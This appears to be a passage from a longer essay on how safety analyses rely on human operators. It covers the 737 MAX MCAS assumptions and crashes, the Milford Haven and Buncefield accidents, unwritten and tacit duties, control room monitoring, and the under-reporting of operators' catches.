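Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard, two grades below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines the reasoning behind this rating. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it with ordinary control movements, and would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which included turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

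Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed them. Pilots had an assigned duty to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, but their duty to recognise at once that it applied was only assumed.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots had three clues: the trim wheel turned beside them, the control column became heavier and the nose went down. Boeing did not simulate a cause of the movement, such as a false sensor reading.

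On a real flight, a false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall. Other alerts would indicate that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed covered none of these effects. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated it in the simulator again and the rating did not change.

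#### What happened on three flights

In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off in a Boeing 737 MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely.

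A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

After that crash, the FAA directed pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened and to leave them off. In March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, leaving only manual trim to correct this. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two short electric trim inputs, which suggests somebody had turned the switches back on.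 MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots' responses differed on the three flights, and none matched what Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not start the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first movement. The movements were harder to recognise than a continuous runaway because they came in bursts of about ten seconds, with pauses between them. The stick shaker and disagreeing instruments also pointed to other problems, which had different checklists. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and was not trying to determine the full causes of the crashes.

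The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same for their aircraft. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then write those methods into its rules. It also asked the FAA to set standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and then to require that aircraft have these systems.

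#### What the FAA has changed

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared readings from both sensors and no longer pushed the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

Broader changes took longer. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. The FAA's list of safety-critical information that manufacturers must disclose now includes the failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. A committee also advised the FAA to review how safety assessments treat human performance. It suggested that manufacturers share their assumptions with airlines and check them against the airlines' experience. The FAA (2022) answered that it would evaluate existing rules, policy and industry standards.

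In August 2024 the FAA standardised its criteria for safety assessments, including those for flight controls, in *System Safety Assessments*. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309 1B*, has sections on justifying assumptions and on action by the flight crew. How much this changes in practice depends on what justification the FAA accepts. A trial with realistic alerts is much stronger evidence for an assumption than a statement that the industry has always made it.

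The FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest 737 MAX model, on 20 October 2026. The approval triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). It also started the deadlines for upgrading US-registered aircraft, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (EconoTimes, 2026). The upgrades, which Congress specified in 2022, are an additional, calculated angle-of-attack reading and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Both should help pilots see what has gone wrong.

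When regulators judge a fault, they still rely on pilots. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA cleared a navigation software problem in the MAX 10 two weeks before the certification, saying that pilots remain in control when it occurs. That may well be correct, since a navigation problem can leave a crew more time than a moving stabiliser does, but it is still a claim about what people can do and needs evidence.

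### Milford Haven refinery, 1994

The pilots had to pick out one problem from a handful of alerts. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced hundreds.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the refinery. In the hours that followed, operators kept sending liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and overfilled a drum meant to catch liquid. A pipe leading from the drum broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

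In its 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the two operators had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. The alarms were also poorly prioritised, so the important ones did not stand out.

An operator may reasonably be expected to respond to a single alarm, but a serious upset sets off many others along with the one that matters. The operator is then much less likely to respond correctly than on a quiet day, and an error rate measured on quiet days is a poor guide to performance during the upset. It is therefore unsafe for an analyst to claim the usual credit for the operator's response without checking how many other alarms will be sounding.

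The displays gave the operators little help in working out the cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the control panel graphics lacked the necessary overviews of the process. An operator who could see the flows into and out of the vessel together might have realised that liquid was building up, even with a false reading from the valve. HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

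The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concluded from the accident that a plant should have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor, and that it should document the response each one requires. If nobody can write down what the operator should do, the alarm does not give the operator a duty anyone can perform. IChemE also recommended that a critically high liquid level in a flare drum promptly trigger removal of the liquid, fast enough to keep the drum from overfilling.

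### What a person needs to perform a duty

These accidents suggest that a person relied on for safety needs an accurate signal, enough time, the authority to act, suitable training, and a signal and controls that the fault has not also affected.

| Condition | Cambrian signallers | 737 MAX pilots | Milford Haven operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful signal | Screen showed lost restrictions as loaded | Real stabiliser movement, mixed with false stall warnings | Shut valve shown as open; no overview of the process |
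| Time | Enough, because trains waited for the check | Often only seconds between nose-down movements | An alarm every 2.4 seconds |
| Authority | Could hold or release trains | Could turn off the electric trim | Unclear; attempts to keep the unit running went on too long |
| Training | Trained for the check but not for the error message | Had a procedure, but no explanation of MCAS before the first crash | Too little for a long and stressful upset |
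| Independence from the fault | None; one thread served both the upload and the screen | One bad sensor set off both MCAS and the false warnings | One upset set off hundreds of alarms |

Strength in one condition cannot always make up for weakness in another. The Cambrian signallers had the time, authority and training to check the screen against the list, but more training in this check would not have helped, because the screen was wrong. Practice might have helped the MAX pilots more, because the movement of the trim wheel was a real clue that they could have learned to tell from the false ones.

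An operator's authority can also be weaker in practice than the written procedure suggests. He may be allowed to shut down a refinery unit but expect criticism if the shutdown proves unnecessary. A safety case that relies on him to stop the unit therefore needs evidence that he would do so while still unsure of the cause. If he waits until he is sure, he may use up the time the analyst assumed he had.

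The person's controls must be independent, as well as the signal. The cutout switches on the MAX stopped MCAS whatever the sensor was reading, but they also disabled the electric trim that pilots would normally use to undo its effects, which made recovery harder. An analyst has to check whether the aircraft, train or plant is safe once the whole response has been carried out.

### Assuming a response and testing it

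Designers can defend their reliance on people. If Boeing's analysts had to assume that pilots never respond, many more flight-control faults would count as catastrophic, and Boeing would have to make each of them far rarer. It would probably do this by adding automation, which could also fail. Pilots also rescue aircraft, as the first of the Lion Air crews did.

A manufacturer that assumed people would respond promptly and correctly was following the guidance, and there was no agreed way to predict their response more accurately. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory".

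This is a good argument for assuming some response, but it does not justify leaving the assumption untested. Boeing already had the simulator and the pilots, so its testers could have introduced a false sensor reading and let the stick shaker and the other warnings follow, instead of moving the stabiliser directly. The NTSB thought more rigorous methods had probably become available since the FAA wrote its guidance in 1988.

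The industry has begun to develop such methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the reports on the MAX accidents and made 15 recommendations on subjects including assumptions about crews, pilots' response times and the use of representative pilots (GAMA, 2023). In December 2024, it published a method for predicting crew errors, judging their severity and validating the results (listed in GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*).

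A simple calculation shows how much testing a claim about people needs. Suppose that n crews face a failure and all of them respond correctly. To be 95 percent confident that the probability of a wrong response is below p, the tester needs enough crews that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

That means 29 crews with no failures for p = 0.1, and 299 for p = 0.01. A manufacturer could realistically run the smaller trial and use it to justify a tenfold reduction in risk. The larger trial would be expensive, and no trial could show that pilots never fail. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they may respond faster than they would on an ordinary flight.

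Testing a person's response also doesn't help if the test leaves out the fault that matters. After the Cambrian incident, Ansaldo's engineers reproduced the failure by stopping the Operation thread on a laboratory copy of the system. That test is much easier to think of after the event, and RAIB accepts that nobody can test every combination of conditions in complex software. But the designers could have asked whether anything that stopped the upload might also leave the screen unchanged. If they had traced both functions through the software, they would have found the shared thread. They could then have given the signallers a separate source of information, or stored the restrictions in memory that did not need checking.

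## Duties nobody wrote down

The check that the signallers at Machynlleth had to make was written in the manual. But no rule tells a driver to phone the track engineers when he feels the train lurch, and no analyst has counted on him doing so, although the call may prevent a derailment.

### What makes a duty unwritten

An unwritten duty is a task that keeps a hazard under control but appears in no safety document, whether as an instruction, a training requirement or a premise in an analysis. People perform it routinely or when the occasion arises, and harm would become more likely if they all stopped.

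Because the last condition depends on paperwork, the same act can be an unwritten duty on one railway and an assigned duty on another. "Unwritten" is also slightly imprecise, since some of these duties may be written down informally, such as on a sticky note beside a control panel. The people who specify the system that replaces the operator rely on the hazard log and the procedures, and may never see the note.

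An unwritten duty is one that the documents leave out, whereas tacit knowledge is what a person knows but cannot put into words. Either can occur without the other. The driver's duty is unwritten, although he can explain the lurch and his phone call in one sentence. A written rule requires the first train after an axle-counter reset to go slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle, but no driver could say exactly how he judges that speed.

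A duty is still written down if a rule leaves it to someone's discretion. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British railway and consulted the drivers' handbook. The handbook suggests that a driver may override the guard or the signaller with "good enough reason". Someone specifying a driverless train can find that phrase and ask drivers what reasons they have had, whereas an unwritten duty gives them no text to start from.

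An unwritten duty is work that the rules don't cover, unlike a workaround, which departs from a rule. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that healthcare staff often complete necessary tasks despite obstacles, which they may not report or fix. A nurse who borrows a drug from another patient's supply because the pharmacy is late may be breaking a rule. Her workaround may protect the patient who needs the drug, but the hospital has to decide whether the rule is wrong before anyone copies her practice into software.

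| What the person does | What the documents say | Can they explain how? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reports a lurch in the track | Nothing | Yes | Unwritten duty |
| Driver judges a slow enough speed after a reset | The rule book requires it | Only in part | Assigned duty that needs tacit knowledge |
| Driver overrides the signaller | The handbook allows it for a good enough reason | Depends on the reason | Assigned duty with discretion |
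| Nurse borrows another patient's drug | Hospital rules forbid it | Yes | Workaround |

### Polanyi on knowing and telling

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains how this is possible. A cyclist knows how to keep his balance but may have no idea how he does it, or an entirely wrong one, and he cycles just as well.

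Polanyi's explanation is that people know things in two ways. They attend to a whole, such as a face or a moving bicycle, while relying on details they do not attend to. If they turn their attention to the details, they lose track of the whole. For example, the word "table" loses its meaning when someone says it twenty times while concentrating on their lips and tongue. Similarly, a driver watching a platform attends to the crowd while relying on small clues about who is unsteady or distracted. To say which clues he uses, he has to attend to the clues themselves, which he never does at work.

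An operator asked about his duties may also give the wrong answer. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were. An operator can likewise respond to a real warning and misidentify it in good faith, so his description of a duty is evidence about the duty rather than a specification of it.

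Polanyi thought that such knowledge could be uncovered. In a similar experiment, some subjects worked out what brought on the shock and deliberately avoided it. He accepted that motion studies, which break a skill into its movements, can identify some of its parts and help with training. These studies remain incomplete because a learner who has mastered every part still has to discover how to coordinate them. Medical students likewise learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook but have to learn to recognise it at the bedside.

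A safety duty can be easy to write down even though the skill it requires may be hard to describe. "Watch for people who may fall from the platform" is a clear entry for a list of duties, even if no driver can say what such a person looks like. It is harder to know whether engineers can turn that judgement into a requirement, but they cannot start trying until the duty is on the list.

### Work as imagined and work that nobody sees

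The people who specify the automation that replaces a driver know much of the driver's job from documents. In the 1950s, French ergonomists were already distinguishing the job on paper from the job in practice. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, uses the current terms, "work as imagined" and "work as done". Work as imagined covers the assumptions, stated or unstated, that people make about how they or others should work. Work as done is what actually happens, in a particular case or as a routine.

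A mismatch does little harm when people plan their own day, because they soon notice that the plan has failed and change it. It is much harder to correct when one group plans work that another group will do later and somewhere else, because the planners get little feedback and their information about the workplace is often incomplete or out of date. Hollnagel adds that imagined work also assumes that the expected conditions will hold. A specification for a driverless train can have this problem at two stages, because the engineers imagine how a machine will do the job and start from rule books whose writers imagined how drivers would do it.

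Hollnagel goes further and argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle. He supports this with argument rather than measurement, and allows that highly regular industries such as chip-making may come close, at considerable cost. But duties can go missing even if only the weaker claim is true, that work as done differs from work as imagined most of the time. He also treats neither version as the correct one. A list of everything drivers do that the rule book omits would include shortcuts, conveniences and mistakes as well as safety duties, and someone would have to sort them.

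Watching the work does not always reveal the duties either. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, the sociologists Star and Strauss (1999) argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. A driver who scans a platform and finds nothing wrong produces none of these. The podcast Talking About Organizations describes three situations from the article, in which the worker, the product or both are out of sight. The driver fits the second, because passengers can see him in his cab but not the fall that his caution prevented.

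The phrase "invisible work" covers more than unwritten safety duties. *Mechanisms of invisibility* traces it to Daniels, who coined it in the mid-1980s for women's unpaid housework and volunteering, and finds that scholars who have since applied it to other jobs disagree on what it means. An unwritten duty is easier to identify, because one only has to check whether the safety documents mention it. The operator's colleagues may know about the duty but consider it too obvious to record.

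### The paper mills

The best-known account of workers losing direct contact with an industrial process is Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). It followed five years of research, according to the *Los Angeles Times* review of the same title (1988). Zuboff observed people at work and recorded what they told her about the arrival of computers. *The Christian Science Monitor*'s "Computer transformations in the world of workers" lists her sites, which included three paper mills, a drug maker, a bank, an insurer and a telecommunications firm.

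Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* reconstructs the book's argument from coded passages. Mill workers had known the process through their bodies, for instance by feeling or smelling the pulp. Computerised control gave them numbers on a screen instead. At first the workers felt overwhelmed because they could no longer see or touch their work, and they distrusted the data. One said the computer made the job easier but also more complicated, because you had to know what a number meant before you could learn to trust it.

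Operators found substitutes for what they had lost. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, mentions that they used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. They also developed mental pictures of the plant. An engineer explained that operators who saw a dash on the screen had to picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

Zuboff called the new abilities "intellective skills", meaning abstraction, explicit inference and step-by-step reasoning about data. She thought that real mastery came when these skills became tacit too. She also blamed disappointing performance on operators' failure to notice, explore and experiment when using their screens. This suggests that computerisation removed some unwritten work, such as smelling the pulp, and created other unwritten work, such as wondering why a reading had drifted.

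The change also happened outside factories. A bank employee told Zuboff that the old bankers were bloodhounds who could smell errors in the manual records, and that nobody could sniff the new technology. The smell was a metaphor, so the example shows that people can lose a feel for their work without losing physical contact with a machine.

For *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) stayed twice near Frogmore Mill in England and watched paper-makers run a small machine from 1902. He interviewed three of them at length, spoke to former employees and read old trade handbooks. The men constantly walked up and down the machine and reached between hot drying cylinders to feel how damp the paper was. They ran a hand over the finished reel to find thin spots. They also listened to the vacuum boxes that suck water from the pulp, because the vacuum gets louder when the pulp is wetter. Krebs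 distinguishes listening to tell whether something is wrong from listening to find out what is wrong, and the paper-makers did both.

Touching the paper and listening to the vacuum both took years of practice, but neither was necessarily a secret. A 1952 handbook told paper-makers to listen to the howl and hum of the suction boxes, and explained how the paper would spoil if a box worked too hard or too little. A skill can therefore be tacit even when the instruction to use it is in print. A specification team that read only the mill's safety documents might still miss that instruction.

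These studies are better evidence that such skills exist than that they prevent accidents. Zuboff studied knowledge and power, and Krebs studied the senses and professional identity. Their workers mostly monitored product quality, and a greasy sheet of paper costs money but doesn't injure anyone. A worker who listens to the machines might also hear a failing bearing before it overheats, but neither study includes a count of such cases. Reaching between hot cylinders is also dangerous, so a moisture sensor may make the mill safer even if it misses something a worker would have felt by hand.

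Zuboff's book should not carry more weight as evidence because it is famous. *I wouldn’t bank on IT* calls her evidence highly contradictory. Burton-Jones found that 153 of the 186 articles citing the book in nine leading information systems journals mentioned it only in passing.

### Nuclear control rooms

Unlike paper-makers, who could touch their machine, nuclear operators spend their shifts in front of panels. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes a field study that tested whether operators do much more in normal operation than wait for an alarm. Roth, Mumaw, Vicente and Burns observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue, hard-wired instruments, and the other had a newer room with slightly more computer technology. They looked for both established ways of monitoring and undocumented techniques.

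Researchers who studied control room operators concluded that monitoring was closer to solving problems than to keeping watch. The operators adapted the control room by reducing meaningless changes on the displays, making important information stand out, and creating information that the designers had not intended to provide. The researchers called this "finishing the design".

An operator might set an alarm slightly above the current level of a slowly filling tank as a reminder to go and check it. The alarm's designer did not intend this use. An engineer who later replaces the panel may restore the original setting without realizing that this removes the reminder.

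Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, report that the difficulties of monitoring and the strategies operators had developed were strongly similar at the two plants they studied. Since the control rooms had different interfaces, the strategies were probably not just ways to compensate for one badly designed panel. Two plants in one country are still a small sample, and a study of how operators monitor cannot show how many accidents their monitoring prevented.

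The findings also qualify Bainbridge's point, drawn from laboratory research, that people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators who rearrange their displays and set themselves reminders are not watching passively, and these habits may make long monitoring shifts possible. If so, a tidier control room that prevents operators from altering anything could make them worse at the job, and a safety analysis that assumes operators stay attentive would depend on habits it does not mention.

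Short trials can miss this kind of dependence. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly describe two studies of flight progress strips, the slips of paper air traffic controllers use to track each aircraft. An experiment found few problems when controllers worked without the strips for a short time. A later qualitative study found that controllers used them in various ways over longer periods, which the experiment had not addressed. Alexander and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how well engineers understand what people do now, which matters most when engineers want to replace those people.

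### Hard cases

A train driver approaches a station, sees that the platform looks crowded, and slows down more than usual, which gives him a better chance of stopping if someone falls. If no safety document mentions crowding, this is an unwritten duty. It is not a workaround, because a speed limit is a maximum and he is free to stay below it. If the rule book tells drivers to adjust their speed to conditions at the station, the duty is assigned, and the driver only has to judge what counts as crowded. If the railway's risk assessment gives a low figure for people struck at platforms on the grounds that drivers approach with care, the duty is assumed. An observer in the cab would see the same behaviour in all three cases and would have to read the documents to tell them apart.

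Suppose a refinery operator opens a small drain on a pipe every cold evening because the man who trained him did. Water collects there and could split the pipe if it froze. Nobody, including the operator, has thought of this, and it isn't in the hazard log. The habit is still an unwritten duty, because the hazard exists whether or not anyone has recognised it, and the definition depends on what the habit does, regardless of what the operator knows. Engineers can also control a hazard without knowing it, as they did on the French high-speed line when they moved speed restrictions into permanent memory to save staff a check.

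The refinery case is hard to capture in a list of duties, because neither starting from the hazard log nor asking "What do you do for safety?" will turn up the drain. Somebody has to notice the habit first, work out what it changes in the pipe, and then ask what would happen if it stopped.

Some operators' habits do not make a system safer. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) points out that an operator's understanding of a system grows with experience and may come to include unproven or incorrect beliefs. In the paper, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true. Likewise, a habit is by definition a safety duty only if it controls a hazard, however firmly operators believe in it.

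Experience alone may never correct such a belief. Suppose a habit prevents something that would otherwise happen once in 50 years. An operator who abandoned the habit would have a 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, chance of seeing nothing go wrong in a 30-year career. If nothing did, he would probably conclude that the habit had been useless. A colleague who kept up a useless habit could likewise credit it with 30 years of safety.

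A habit can also improve safety when the operator's explanation for it is false. An operator may tap a gauge every hour because he wrongly believes this wakes up the sensor. But the walk to the gauge takes him past a pump, and he would hear if the pump were running badly. Like Polanyi's cyclist, he should carry on even though his explanation is wrong. Engineers who remove the gauge because tapping it is pointless would also remove the hourly visit to the pump. They need to check every effect of the habit, including those the operator has never mentioned.

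### Whether "tacit" is an excuse

A sceptical manager could say that claims about tacit knowledge are too convenient, because nobody can refute a claim about knowledge that its owner cannot express. A company that has never documented its procedures properly can call the missing parts tacit, and so can workers who fear for their jobs.

Workers have a motive to protect their jobs. *Externalizing Knowledge*, which discusses the workers in Zuboff's book, notes that a company no longer needs them once it has put their knowledge and actions into a form that machines can use. Hunter and colleagues found their railway interviewees through the drivers' union, ASLEF, and the interviewees showed little desire to see drivers removed. Their opinion on driverless trains should therefore be treated with care, although they were not hostile to technology in general and liked the idea of displays that would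 help drivers read signals. Alexander and colleagues, who want engineers to study operators more closely, also warn that people glorify human operators as often as they malign them.

Managers have interests too. Burton-Jones quotes workers in Zuboff's study who thought management was afraid to let them learn too much about how the new system worked. A manager who has promised savings from automation has a motive to believe that the rule book describes the whole job, so neither managers' nor workers' confidence is good evidence of what the job contains.

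The objection is much weaker if nobody may use the word "tacit" as an argument. Anyone who claims that operators perform an unwritten duty should be able to name the hazard, say what the operators do about it, and show that harm would be more likely without it. Others can then check the claim by watching the work, examining the equipment or running a trial. The driver's phone call about the track would easily meet this standard, and so would the refinery drain once someone had understood it. "You need thirty years' experience to run this plant" would not, because it doesn't specify a hazard or an action.

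Duties are often hidden because of poor documentation, and the solution is to write them down. The 1952 handbook shows that people can record at least part of even a skill that depends on hearing. But a company that asks its operators to list everything they do, while planning to use the list to replace them, gives them a reason to leave things out. The duties they omit stay hidden, as do those they could not describe.

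## Why operators' corrections are missing from safety records

Safety records contain surprisingly little evidence that train drivers and pilots prevent accidents. An engineer might look there to check what workers and managers say about a job, since both have reasons to slant their accounts.

A catch is an occasion when an operator notices and corrects a hazardous event before it causes harm. Afterwards the train, aircraft or storage tank is back in its normal state, and investigators have no damage to examine. Operators tend to regard the correction as ordinary work, like slowing down for a crowded platform. If they do decide to report it, the form is probably designed to record what went wrong.

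### A model of catches

Suppose that hazardous events arise at a rate of L per hour and that the operator catches a share p of them. If every event he misses causes an accident, the accident rate is

A = L(1 − p)

Suppose hazardous events occur once per 1,000 hours and operators catch 99.9% of them. Accidents then happen once in a million hours. Over 10 million hours, operators face 10,000 hazardous events, catch 9,990 and miss 10, and only those 10 appear in the accident record.

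If a machine takes over and catches a share q of the events, the accident rate becomes L(1 − q). When q is 0.99, the machine misses one event in 100, while the person missed one in 1,000. There is then an accident every 100,000 hours, ten times as many as with the person. If the duty was hidden and nobody built it into the machine, q is 0, and accidents happen every 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as with the person.

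An engineer who has only the accident record cannot predict which of these will happen, because many combinations of L and p produce the same record:

| Hazardous events | Share the operator catches | Accidents with the operator | Accidents with a machine that catches 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.999 | 1 per million hours | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 0.9 | 1 per million hours | 1 per 10 million hours |
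| 1 per million hours | 0 | 1 per million hours | 1 per 100 million hours |

The same machine makes the first system ten times more dangerous, the second ten times safer and the third a hundred times safer. Installing it multiplies the accident rate by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The engineer therefore needs to know p, but the record gives only the product L(1 − p).

A trial of the machine may not show whether it is as safe as the operator either. In the first system, a machine with q of 0.99 has about a 90 percent chance of running for 10,000 hours without an accident, although it is ten times worse than the operator. In aviation, where accidents are very rare, a safety measure can take up to six years to show an effect in the accident statistics, according to an estimate cited in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019).

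People inside an organisation sometimes know L when outsiders do not. Bishop (2018, in *HC2AS*) described a funds transfer system in a post to a system safety mailing list. The system had a software problem every day or so, but it never lost any money because staff analysed and fixed each problem as it came up. It looked extremely reliable from outside, and Bishop remarked that a naive observer might give the computer all the credit.

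The model leaves out hazards that people create. It also assumes that every missed event causes an accident, although another safeguard or luck often prevents one. If only a share s of missed events cause accidents, the accident rate is L(1 − p)s, and the engineer has a third unknown to find.

### How much goes unreported

Counting catches as well as accidents would solve this problem only if operators reported their catches. Suppose they report one catch in ten. In the example above, the files would contain 999 catches and 10 accidents, and an analyst would calculate that operators catch 999 events out of 1,009, or 99 percent. A machine that also catches 99 percent would appear to perform as well as the operators, but replacing them with it would increase accidents tenfold.

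*Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots' reporting rate*, by Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, compared pilots' safety reports with data from aircraft recorders for 123,140 flights at a major European airline between 2019 and 2021. The recorders flagged 3,702 events, such as excessive speed or a warning that the ground was too close. Pilots reported 398 of them, or 10.75 percent.

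Pilots reported only about a fifth of events even in the highest severity band. They reported only 4.34 percent of the events that could lead to an aircraft leaving the runway, although these had the highest average severity. They reported 54 percent of the events that could lead to a mid-air collision, a category that includes some alerts that pilots must report. But operators do not always follow reporting rules. Three of the four Cambrian drivers did not report the missing speed restrictions, although the Rule Book required them to.

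These figures are for flights that strayed outside set limits, and many catches happen before an aircraft reaches any limit. Pilots might report catches more readily than deviations, since a catch reflects well on them. Earlier research cited by Nichanian and colleagues found that pilots were more willing to report problems with weather or hardware than their own errors. But a recorder does not flag a problem that a pilot prevented, so nobody will ask why the pilot did not report it. The reporting rate for catches is unknown and could be well below one in ten.

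### Buncefield, 2005

Staff at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire repeatedly corrected the same fault, but no one in charge learned how often it happened. The official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), which the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency published after the criminal trials ended.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and set off three alarms in turn as the tank filled. A separate switch, set higher than the alarms, was supposed to close the incoming pipelines automatically. The tank returned to service after maintenance on 31 August 2005. Its gauge then stuck 14 times, about once a week, before the explosion on 11 December.

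A stuck gauge is dangerous because it keeps showing a believable level while the tank fills. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody properly established why the gauge kept sticking.

Supervisors only sometimes logged the sticking as a fault. The depot had an electronic defect log, but staff used it inconsistently, especially when a quick fix had cleared the symptom. The 14 failures were not in it, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed. Motherwell's staff might have noticed the pattern from their own call-outs, but they did not ask why the depot needed them so often.

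The shift system made the pattern harder to see. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes, unpaid, to hand over to the next shift. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines that fed the depot, and it recorded the situation at the end of the shift, not what had happened during it. It had no place for a supervisor to report having freed the gauge earlier in the shift.

The supervisors did not trust the equipment. They had brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. One of them asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Their distrust was good evidence of a defect, but the depot had no system for counting the failures and reporting them to senior managers.

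Tank 912's existing switch did not work either. It needed a padlock to hold a test lever in the working position, but the contractor's staff had not fitted it and seem to have thought it was only there to prevent tampering. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, so each problem made the depot depend more on the other device, but managers never looked at the two problems together.

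At 03:05 on 11 December the displayed level for Tank 912 stuck below all three alarm points, so no alarm sounded. The supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, and the tank's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and just after 06:00 the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

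Until that morning, the accident record and the defect log showed nothing wrong with the gauge, but a count of the supervisors' corrections would have shown that this safety device was failing every week. Some of the 14 failures may have been harmless, for instance if the tank was far from full, but the count would still have justified replacing the gauge. Since the end of August, the supervisors had been performing the hidden duty of recognising when the gauge was stuck. If the company had used the defect log to specify an automatic system for filling tanks, it would have had no reason to include a way of doing this.

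### Nurses who fix the problem and move on

The staff at Buncefield could have fallen into this habit without being lazy or secretive. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson saw it among conscientious hospital nurses, whom they observed at work for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When a nurse found supplies missing or equipment broken, she usually got what her patient needed as quickly as she could and went back to the bedside. She seldom told anyone who could have stopped the problem from recurring.

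Tucker and Edmondson called this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving means also addressing the cause, and nurses rarely did it. Hospitals valued nurses who could cope without help, and nurses had little time between patients to report a problem they considered solved. But the ward upstairs might run out of the same supplies the next day, and another nurse would have to solve the problem from scratch.

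### NASA's search for successes

Researchers can ask operators about corrections they don't volunteer. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots during breaks between flights and asked each to describe something unplanned that had happened in routine work. Pilots described, for example, announcing over a shared radio frequency that they had hit a bird. The announcement let the crew behind them and the controllers act on the warning, though it did nothing for their own flight. The pilots also listened to other crews' voices for signs of stress or inexperience.

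The study also covered 12 air traffic controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. Ten estimated that they adapted to circumstances at least once in every session at their position, and a shift contains several sessions. Nine said they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified at least once a week, and seven of those nine said they did so daily.

All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe in detail what they had done right. They saw adapting to routine disturbances as "what they get paid to do". They thought colleagues might be reluctant to report a success unless it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud to a landing in bad weather.

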